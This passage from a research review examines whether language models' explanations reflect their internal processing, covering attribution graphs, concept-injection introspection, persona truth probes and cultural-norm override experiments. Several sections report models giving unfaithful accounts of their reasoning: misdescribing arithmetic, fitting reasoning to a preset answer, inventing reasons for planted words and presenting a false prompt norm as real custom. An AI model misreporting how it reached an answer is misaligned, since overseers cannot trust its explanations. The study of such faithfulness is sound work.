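Bhan and colleagues also found a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes faithful rationales from unfaithful ones. Adding it while the models explained linked facts made 8.7% to 11.1% of the unfaithful rationales faithful by their measure. Suppressing a direction associated with hallucination did the same for 8.5% to 10.0%. Both changes may mostly have helped the models name the right director rather than report how they reached the answer.

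### Two ways to add 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known case in which a model's explanation did not match its internal activity. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

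The researchers found the routes with attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. The method replaces parts of the model with a substitute whose components are easier to interpret. One component might respond to numbers ending in 6. For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly the active components affect one another and the answer, then draw the main links as a graph. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they also suppress components in the real model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

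One case shows that a rationale can be clear and mathematically correct but wrong about how the model got its answer, but it can't show how often this happens. The problem may also be unusually common in addition, because a model can learn to add from millions of sums and learn to explain addition from textbooks, and nothing in that training requires the two to match. Opinions are different because people often write their reasons beside them. If a model was trained on many texts that condemn divorce because it shames a family, the association between divorce and shame could shape both its rating and its rationale.

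*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post on the two papers, describes another mismatch. Claude first settled on the number a calculation should end with, then found steps that led to it. Reasoning can therefore be made to fit an answer even when it is written before the answer.

### Comparing which words mattered

Attribution is easier to automate than tracing a route, which takes a lot of work for each prompt. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to an output, so researchers can compare the words that mattered for an answer with those that mattered for its explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 post-hoc explanations from two Llama models. The collection, called the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, covers multiple-choice questions on common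 sense and school science.

They used two attribution methods. LIME hides different sets of words 500 times and estimates each word's effect on the probability of the output. Layer integrated gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text. In both cases, the researchers ranked the words by importance and calculated the Spearman correlation between the ranking for the answer and the ranking for the explanation:

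ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (m × (m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose "Indonesia", "devout", "children" and "quarrelled" rank first to fourth for the divorce rating, but third, first, second and fourth for the explanation. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 36 ÷ 60, or 0.4. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

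Average correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and from 0.39 to 0.46 with layer integrated gradients. Correlations also varied between explanations of the same answer. For the larger model on common-sense questions, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.05 with LIME and the best averaged 0.32. Explanations of correct answers weren't reliably better matched than explanations of incorrect ones.

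Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the best-matched of five explanations to the worst. On the same questions, the larger model's average LIME correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Training it only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the improvement apparently depended on contrasting them with the worst. The gains carried over to new sets of questions but mostly did not carry over from one attribution method to the other.

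That last result is a serious problem for treating the score as a measure of faithfulness. The two methods chose the same best match from five explanations only about 20% of the time, which is no better than chance, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement between the methods as moderate. Training a model with one method teaches it to score well by that method, which may or may not bring its explanations closer to what produced its answers.

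Even if the methods agreed, the score would measure consistency. It compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the explanation, but doesn't check what the explanation claims about them. For example, the word "Indonesia" might lower a divorce rating through a crude stereotype and also prompt an explanation about the teachings of a particular faith. The score would be high because the word influenced both, though the explanation never mentions the stereotype. A true explanation can also score badly. If the model correctly writes that the couple's children made no difference to its rating, the word "children" strongly affected the explanation but not the rating.

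Admoni and colleagues accept this distinction and call their measure self-consistency. Bhan and colleagues raise the related objection that such comparisons show what an output depended on but not what the hidden states represented.

### Reporting a planted concept

A model can accurately report what produced its answers only if it has some access to its own internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this access by adding vectors that represent concepts to the internal activity of Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject thoughts into its activity and asked whether it detected anything, adding the vector while the model processed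 the question.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the word, identified the word correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released models reported one.

Further controls ruled out some simpler explanations.

- Injections might make the model say yes to anything. But the same vectors didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no.
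- The injected word might make the model claim a detection so that it could talk about the word. Lindsey therefore let the model name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.
- Any disturbance might feel unusual to the model. Random vectors worked only at much greater strength, and even then in just nine of 100 trials.

Lindsey also told the model in the prompt that half of the trials were controls, so it had reason to expect that there would often be nothing to find. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, uses the same wording.

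Lindsey's experiment with planted answers is more relevant to stated reasons. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. The model was more likely to say it had meant the word if Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" while it read the sentence. Adding the vector only after the planted reply did not have this effect.

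The choice blindness experiments left open whether models were just rereading their earlier text. Here the text was the same with and without the vector, so the model must have used its stored internal activity to judge whether the word was its own. But when it accepted "bread", it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, although the real cause was Lindsey's vector. The model could use the content of its earlier state without correctly identifying the source of that content.

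A model that says "I was thinking about family shame" reports a concept. If it says "I rated the divorce 4 because of family shame," it also claims that the concept affected the rating. A 20% success rate for the first kind of report doesn't establish how reliable the second kind is. Lindsey stresses that models usually failed even at the simpler task of reporting a concept, and that the injections put them in a situation unlike anything in training or ordinary use.

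### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which internal representations a model can report at all. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate the average effect of a small change in a hidden state on the final layer:

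J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ over many positions in 1,000 prompts

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ, then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a token, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts shows what a state generally makes the model likely to say, regardless of how the model uses it in a particular text. The researchers can also swap two words' directions in a hidden state without changing the rest of the state.

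When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens readout of its internal activity just before the model named it. When they replaced soccer with rugby in that activity, the model reported rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then tested whether the part of a representation that the lens can express in words matters more for reports than the rest. They split vectors like Lindsey's into these two parts. The expressible part made up only 6% to 7% of each vector's variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. They scaled both changes to the same size. When they also kept the remainder from re-entering the expressible part in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

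In another test, the models named concepts injected through the lens in most trials. This rate is not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the researchers had already written the start of the reply, saying that something had been detected, and the models only had to supply the word.

The lens also supplies the step missing from NeuroFaith's test of linked facts. Sonnet represented "spider" internally, without writing it, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing that representation with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

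Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model found the animal before it computed the answer. If the vector for "spider" already contained the number 8, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

These results make accurate reports more plausible, because some of the concepts a model can put into words also help to produce its answers. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. A rationale that listed those steps would be right about their order, even if it misdescribed how the model did each calculation, as Haiku did with 36 + 59.

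But Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can report information it isn't using for its current task. They gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often during this task as during the others, but the continuation didn't depend on it.

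By contrast, when the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. The count appeared only when the researchers asked for it or set a task that required it. This could explain how a model can give a sensible reason for what it did without having used that reason, in that form, at the time.

The same could happen with attitudes. A model might give a rating of 4 because it has learned to associate "Indonesia" with low numbers, and form a reportable representation of family shame only when asked to explain the rating. Its hidden states would then represent shame while it wrote the explanation, and someone who examined only those states would wrongly conclude that the explanation was faithful.

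### What can go wrong with probes and interventions

The Spanish passage illustrates the main objection to probes. A probe trained on the hidden states would have found the language in every task, but the model used that representation in only some of them. A probe can also learn a shortcut. If most of the training prompts with low divorce ratings mention religion, a probe meant to detect disapproval may be detecting religion instead. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on new topics and wordings. They can also train the same probe on shuffled labels, after which it should do no better than guessing on new examples. These checks show whether the probe detects what it should, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

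Interventions have a different weakness. They can put a model into states it would never reach by itself. When Lindsey injected a concept too strongly, the model wrote about it obsessively or produced garbled text. Milder damage is harder to notice. If weakening the model's representation of shame moves the divorce rating from 4 to 5, shame may have been keeping the rating down, or the disruption may have pushed the rating towards the middle of the scale.

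Making a random change of the same size, or a change to an unrelated concept, helps to separate these possibilities, since either should move the rating much less. Researchers can also try changes of several strengths and check that the model can still do other tasks, as Lindsey did by testing whether models could still copy out the sentence they were reading. Replacing part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another ordinary prompt is often safer than adding an artificial vector, because each part comes from normal activity, though the combination may still be unusual.

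Changing one concept alone is as hard inside the model as in the text of a story. As Lindsey acknowledges, a concept vector may carry meanings other than the intended one. A vector for family shame, taken from stories about shamed families, will probably also partly represent religion, conflict and a general sense of something bad. If removing it raises the rating, any of these could be responsible. Comparing it with vectors for religion and for conflict without shame would narrow down the cause.

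An unchanged rating is as ambiguous here as it is after a text edit, and the vector may also have captured shame badly. Gurnee and colleagues tested more broadly whether one swap would work for many different questions. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often where the original concept was weakly present in the lens before the swap.

Even a successful intervention may not show that a model reports causes. Suppose weakening a model's representation of shame raises the rating and also makes the model less likely to cite shame. The model's explanation might depend on whether shame affected the rating, or it might just mention whatever concepts are active. To tell these apart, a researcher would need two sets of prompts in which shame is equally active, one where weakening it changes the rating and one where it doesn't. A model that reports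 causes should cite shame much more often in the first set, while one that mentions whatever is active should cite it about equally often in both.

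## What role-played and cultural stances look like inside the model

When a model playing a role rates divorce a 4, its "underlying view" could mean either whatever produced that rating or what the model represents about divorce outside the role. A rationale written in character can't show which is which, but hidden states might. Researchers have examined hidden states while models spoke as historical figures, gave advice for named countries and answered questions about housing.

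### What a model represents as true during role-play

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that an invisible aether carries light waves, though it would call this false in its own voice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether such a role also changes which claims the model represents as true. The 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have recognised as false.

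The researchers trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, with no persona involved. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth.

After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers for each persona, the resulting models answered questions about their identity in character 98.4% of the time. But the probe's score for falsehoods the persona would have believed, such as the existence of the aether, moved only 0.05 towards true, to 0.43. Statements that were true and accepted in the persona's time scored 0.86. The falsehoods had already scored 0.38 before the fine-tuning, so the 0.43 doesn't mean that the role made the model half believe them. The probe apparently rates old theories that sound plausible as less false than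 ordinary falsehoods.

The probe can register larger shifts. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it give malicious answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a version of Llama trained this way, the probe's scores for false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards true.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had the persona state a claim, then replied that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned Llama models defended 14.2% of the falsehoods that the persona would have believed, 0.5% of the matched falsehoods and 64.9% of the truths accepted in the persona's time. Models' common tendency to give in to pressure can't explain why they defended the truths so much more often. They frequently stayed in character while withdrawing a claim. For example, a model playing Darwin might give up the aether as soon as someone questioned it.

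More intensive training had a larger effect. In Open Character Training, researchers write a short description of a character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer responses that fit the description, and then train it on the character's reflections about itself. Llama models trained this way defended 62.3% of the persona's false beliefs. Those beliefs also moved 0.20 further towards true than the matched falsehoods did, whereas ordinary persona fine-tuning produced no such difference.

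These results concern the second meaning of "underlying". For factual claims, what a model represents as true outside a role mostly persists during ordinary role-play. A model's in-character explanation of the aether might still be faithful to why it gave that answer in the role.

### The trace a role leaves

Giving the model a persona in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, lowered the scores for every kind of statement, including true ones. Chat formatting alone can shift the scores, so the drop itself means little, but its size differed by kind of statement. Before the persona prompt, falsehoods that the persona would have believed scored nearly the same as the matched falsehoods. With the prompt, at one layer of Llama, scores for the falsehoods that the persona would have believed fell by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for the matched falsehoods and 1.61 for the truths accepted in the persona's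 time.

The claims the persona would have endorsed therefore looked less false than the matched claims, although neither kind looked true. At a later layer, the difference was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

These figures are in the probe's raw units, so the 0.86 isn't comparable with the 0.05 from fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. The difference was only 0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1, and it was positive for just nine of the 15 personas. The evidence for a trace is therefore good in Llama but weak in Qwen.

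It is also unclear what the trace consists of. The model may lean slightly towards the persona's beliefs, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the probe may partly measure how likely a sentence is to appear in a given context. A prompt about Victorian England makes a sentence about the aether more likely, but has little effect on the likelihood of a falsehood that no Victorian would have written.

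A related experiment partly supports the second explanation. The researchers put 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the prompt instead of naming the persona. The difference in Llama was 0.88 with these facts, 0.67 with facts from other personas' lives, and about 0.35 with neutral encyclopedia facts, so much of the effect in Llama didn't depend on the particular person. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive difference.

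Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish the falsehoods that the persona would have believed from the matched ones. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction in the hidden states was almost unrelated to the truth probe's (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 0 means unrelated). A model can evidently store information about what people once believed separately from what it represents as true. It needs the former to simulate someone's attitude, but doesn't have to change the latter.

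### Why a truth probe can't settle an opinion

All the persona statements concerned matters of fact. The instructions for writing the believed falsehoods ruled out religious claims, aesthetic opinions and anything still open to debate. That would have excluded "divorce is rarely justifiable", because people don't agree on whether it is true or false. In the tests of emergent misalignment, the researchers did label some moral claims as true, such as "torturing animals for entertainment is morally wrong". But few people would dispute those claims, and the researchers didn't test the historical personas on them.

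A model answering as an Indonesian may also have no conflict between its role and the truth. It can represent "many Indonesians think divorce shames both families" as true both in the role and outside it, and use that belief to arrive at a 4. This 4 would then differ from its 9 outside the role because of whose values it applied, not because it changed what it took to be true.

For a closer test, a researcher could train a probe for approval on actions that the model approves or disapproves of in its own voice, then apply it while the model answers as an Indonesian. If the hidden states still showed approval of divorce as the model wrote 4, the model would still be representing the view it holds outside the role. The researcher would first have to show that the probe tracked the model's own approval and not just positive language.

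### How a country changes the hidden states

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) study "underlying" in the first sense, whatever drove the answer, for cultural advice. They built CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios that covers 75 countries and draws on the Cultural Atlas, a collection of profiles describing common customs. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is not to open gifts immediately, so the host should put it aside.

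Three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, generated free-text answers about what the person should do under eight conditions. The first seven gave either no cultural information or one or more of the country, a relevant value and the documented norm. The last named the country but stated the opposite norm, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving." Two other models classified each answer by whether it matched the documented norm. The rest of this section calls matching answers "aligned".

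| Information in the prompt | Llama, aligned answers | Gemma, aligned answers | Qwen, aligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and documented norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Naming the country helped, but one false sentence left all three models with fewer aligned answers than they gave with no cultural information.

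The hidden states also suggest what the models assume when the prompt names no country. Arif and colleagues compared the state just before each answer with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models. The more naming a country changed the state, the more it improved the answers (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). A model's answer without a cultural frame may therefore lean towards American customs. If this is also true of attitudes, the 9 on divorce would be no more neutral than the 4.

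The states also reflected some real cultural similarity. Across 43 countries, the hidden states tended to be similar for countries whose people gave similar answers in the World Values Survey, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52. Controlling for geography reduced these only to 0.23 to 0.44. But the effect of the false norms shows that other text can easily override the cultural information in the models.

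### Tracing the answer to a sentence in the prompt

Arif and colleagues first tested how early they could predict the outcome. They trained a probe on hidden states from just before the answer began to predict whether the model would resist the contradictory norm, meaning its answer would still be aligned. They evaluated the probe with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case of resistance above a randomly chosen failure to resist, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, well above a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

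The probe shows that the outcome was fairly easy to read from the hidden states before the models wrote anything. It doesn't show that the writing had no effect, because the models always chose the most likely next token. The prompt therefore fixed the whole answer in advance, including any influence earlier sentences had on later ones.

The next experiments changed the internal activity of Llama and Gemma by interfering with attention, which models use to draw on stored information from earlier tokens. The researchers blocked attention to the contradictory norm from every position after the user's message. The norm stayed in the prompt, but the models couldn't use it directly while answering. On 400 scenarios, this raised aligned answers from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma. When the prompt never stated the norm, the figures were 58.8% and 68.0%, so blocking removed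 nearly all of the norm's effect.

Blocking attention in only a few middle layers produced 73% of the full effect in Llama and 86% in Gemma. Blocking it in a later group of layers didn't produce this effect, and neither did blocking attention to the country or to an equally long part of the scenario.

Most of Qwen's layers lack the kind of attention this method needs, so the researchers also tried norm erasure on all three models. Norm erasure replaces the hidden states of the norm's tokens with the scenario text's average state. Erasing the norm before the middle layers raised the share of aligned answers by 43.0 percentage points in Llama, 54.0 in Gemma and 29.5 in Qwen. Erasing it after those layers raised the share by only about 8 points, presumably because the norm's content had already reached the positions that produced the answer.

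The contradictory norm overrode the models' information about the countries but did not erase it. In scenarios that Llama answered correctly from the country alone, only 25.5% of its answers stayed aligned when the prompt stated the norm. Blocking the norm raised this to 88.9%. In scenarios that Llama got wrong from the country alone, blocking the norm raised aligned answers only from 7.3% to 13.9%.

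How much a model relied on the sentence depended heavily on its apparent source. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5.0% to 7.5% of answers were aligned. When the user expressed doubt about it, the share rose to 43.2% for Llama, 59.5% for Gemma and 91.0% for Qwen.

In all these experiments, the models advised someone in a country rather than speaking as a person from it, and the scenarios were mostly about customs, so the results may not fully apply to a first-person opinion on divorce.

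### An answer justified by culture may rest on the prompt

A prompt might include a web page saying that Indonesians regard divorce as an ordinary private matter. The model might then rate divorce 8 and explain that Indonesian society respects individual choice. A reader would probably think the answer reflected what the model had learned about Indonesia, though the rating might depend mostly on the web page.

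The CultureLens answers often obscured this kind of dependence. When the prompt stated a contradictory norm, Llama restated it as fact in 75.3% of its answers, Gemma in 85.2% and Qwen in 58.2%. Nearly all the answers presented their advice as the custom of the named country. For example, Llama answered that declining a second helping was polite in Sweden when the prompt gave only the country, but impolite there when the prompt stated the opposite norm.

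Arif and colleagues also coded each model's justifications for 12 multiple-choice answers that the contradictory norm supported. Llama gave a cultural justification of its own in eight cases and cited the stated norm in three. In one, it said that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean, which the prompt had not said. Gemma invented a justification in six cases and cited the norm in the other six. Qwen cited the norm in all 12, and in four it added that the country's usual practice was different.

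Judged as a cue test, Qwen acknowledged the sentence and Llama usually didn't. But the study did not directly test whether these justifications were faithful, and it had very few cases, only twelve per model. Its attention experiments used free-text answers, while these justifications accompanied multiple-choice answers, and it did not block attention in Qwen.

The norm stated in the prompt also may not have caused every choice that matched it. Llama chose the option contrary to the documented norm in 24.4% of cases when the prompt gave only the country, and in 64.0% when the prompt also stated a norm that contradicted the documented one. More than a third of the choices that matched the stated norm might therefore have occurred without it, just as some answers in the cue tests would have switched without the cue.

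To test this, a researcher could combine the two parts of the study by blocking the norm in the Spanish case and having the model choose and explain again. If the choice changed and the remark about unclean hands disappeared, the sentence in the prompt would have produced both. If only the choice changed, the model would probably make that remark about Spain anyway.

Llama's stated reasons may also leave out the conflict between a false norm and what it has learned because its hidden states represent that conflict only weakly. Before any fine-tuning, the hidden states of Llama and Gemma distinguished contradictory norms from true ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.69 and 0.67, compared with 0.85 for Qwen). After the models were trained to correct contradictory norms, the scores rose to between 0.94 and 0.98.

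### Comparing personas in the text with personas in the activity

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's written reasoning with its hidden states step by step, which none of the experiments above did. It studied eight "reasoning personas", including planner, explorer and verifier. These are ways of working on a problem and are unrelated to nationality or opinion. The questions came from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

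The researchers got a direction for each persona much as NeuroFaith did for concepts, by comparing a model's average hidden states when it had instructions to behave that way and when it had instructions not to. Another model then labelled every paragraph of reasoning with the persona that it expressed. The researchers ranked the eight directions by their strength in the hidden states for that paragraph and scored the match:

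mean reciprocal rank = average of 1 ÷ the rank of the labelled persona

A paragraph that reads like planning scores 1 if the planner direction is strongest and 1/3 if that direction is third strongest.

| Model | Ranking by hidden states | Always ranking the commonest label first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |

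A random ranking would score 0.34 on average. Rankings based on the hidden states scored higher in every model, though only barely in Qwen. In two of the four models, they scored lower than a ranking that ignored the hidden states and always put the most common labels first. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the evidence only partially supports a match between the text and the internal activity.

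The match could be weak even if the text described the reasoning accurately. Each paragraph received only one label, though a paragraph can plan and verify at once. The eight directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to two to four independent ones. If the planner and verifier directions are similar, we can't clearly tell from the hidden states which persona is active.

The design could still be useful for rationales about divorce. A researcher could label each sentence as being about religion, shame or violence and check whether the corresponding direction was strongest as the model wrote it. The researcher would need to compare the result with always guessing the most common label. Because models exaggerate what people from one country have in common, always guessing "religion" for Indonesia might score well without any information from inside the model. Even a good match would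 not show what produced the rating.

### Why one null result says little

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* includes an analysis of simulated attitudes inside the models. The researchers looked for a pattern in how Qwen 2.5 14B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 12B represented the distance to a housing project. They wrote 128 prompts that mentioned a distance of an eighth of a mile, 2 miles, 10 miles or 50 miles. Some asked about attitudes to housing, and others were controls that only mentioned the distance.

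At a layer three-quarters of the way through each model, they averaged the hidden states for the words that gave the distance. They then measured how different these states were for each pair of distances and calculated:

score = correlation with real distance in attitude prompts − the same correlation in control prompts

A positive score means the hidden states followed real distance more closely when the question was about attitudes. The scores were −0.286 for Qwen, 0.000 for Phi and +0.171 for Gemma, and all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. The researchers conclude only that this analysis found no pattern shared by the three models.

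The models must have had some internal representation of distance that affected their answers, because changing the distance in the prompt changed their average support for the project. In the main experiment, moving the project from 2 miles away to an eighth of a mile away reduced average support by 0.64 points in Qwen, 0.27 in Phi and 0.87 in Gemma.

Several features of the analysis could have hidden that information. The score is a difference, so a model that represented distance equally well in both kinds of prompt would score 0. Four distances make only six pairs, which is very few for a correlation. The analysis also assumed that the further apart two distances were on a logarithmic scale, the less similar their states would be, but a model might need only to distinguish "near my home" from "not near my home". Hidden states also reflect only the text up to that point, so if a prompt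 gave the distance before asking for an opinion, the states for the distance words could not yet contain a response to it.

Keeping to one main analysis was still sensible, because researchers who try dozens of layers and measures will eventually find a pattern by chance. But a null result from one analysis rules out only one pattern in one place. The researchers examined other layers and ways of averaging as secondary checks, but they say that a firm test would need new prompts and that identifying a mechanism would need interventions.

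The housing analysis concerns the first meaning of "underlying", since it looks for something behind the role-played answers. It did not examine what the models represented about housing outside the role, or whether their stated reasons were accurate. A researcher could learn more about both the causes of the answers and the stated reasons by inserting the hidden states for "2 miles" into an otherwise identical prompt about a project an eighth of a mile away, then checking whether support rises and whether the model stops citing distance as an objection.
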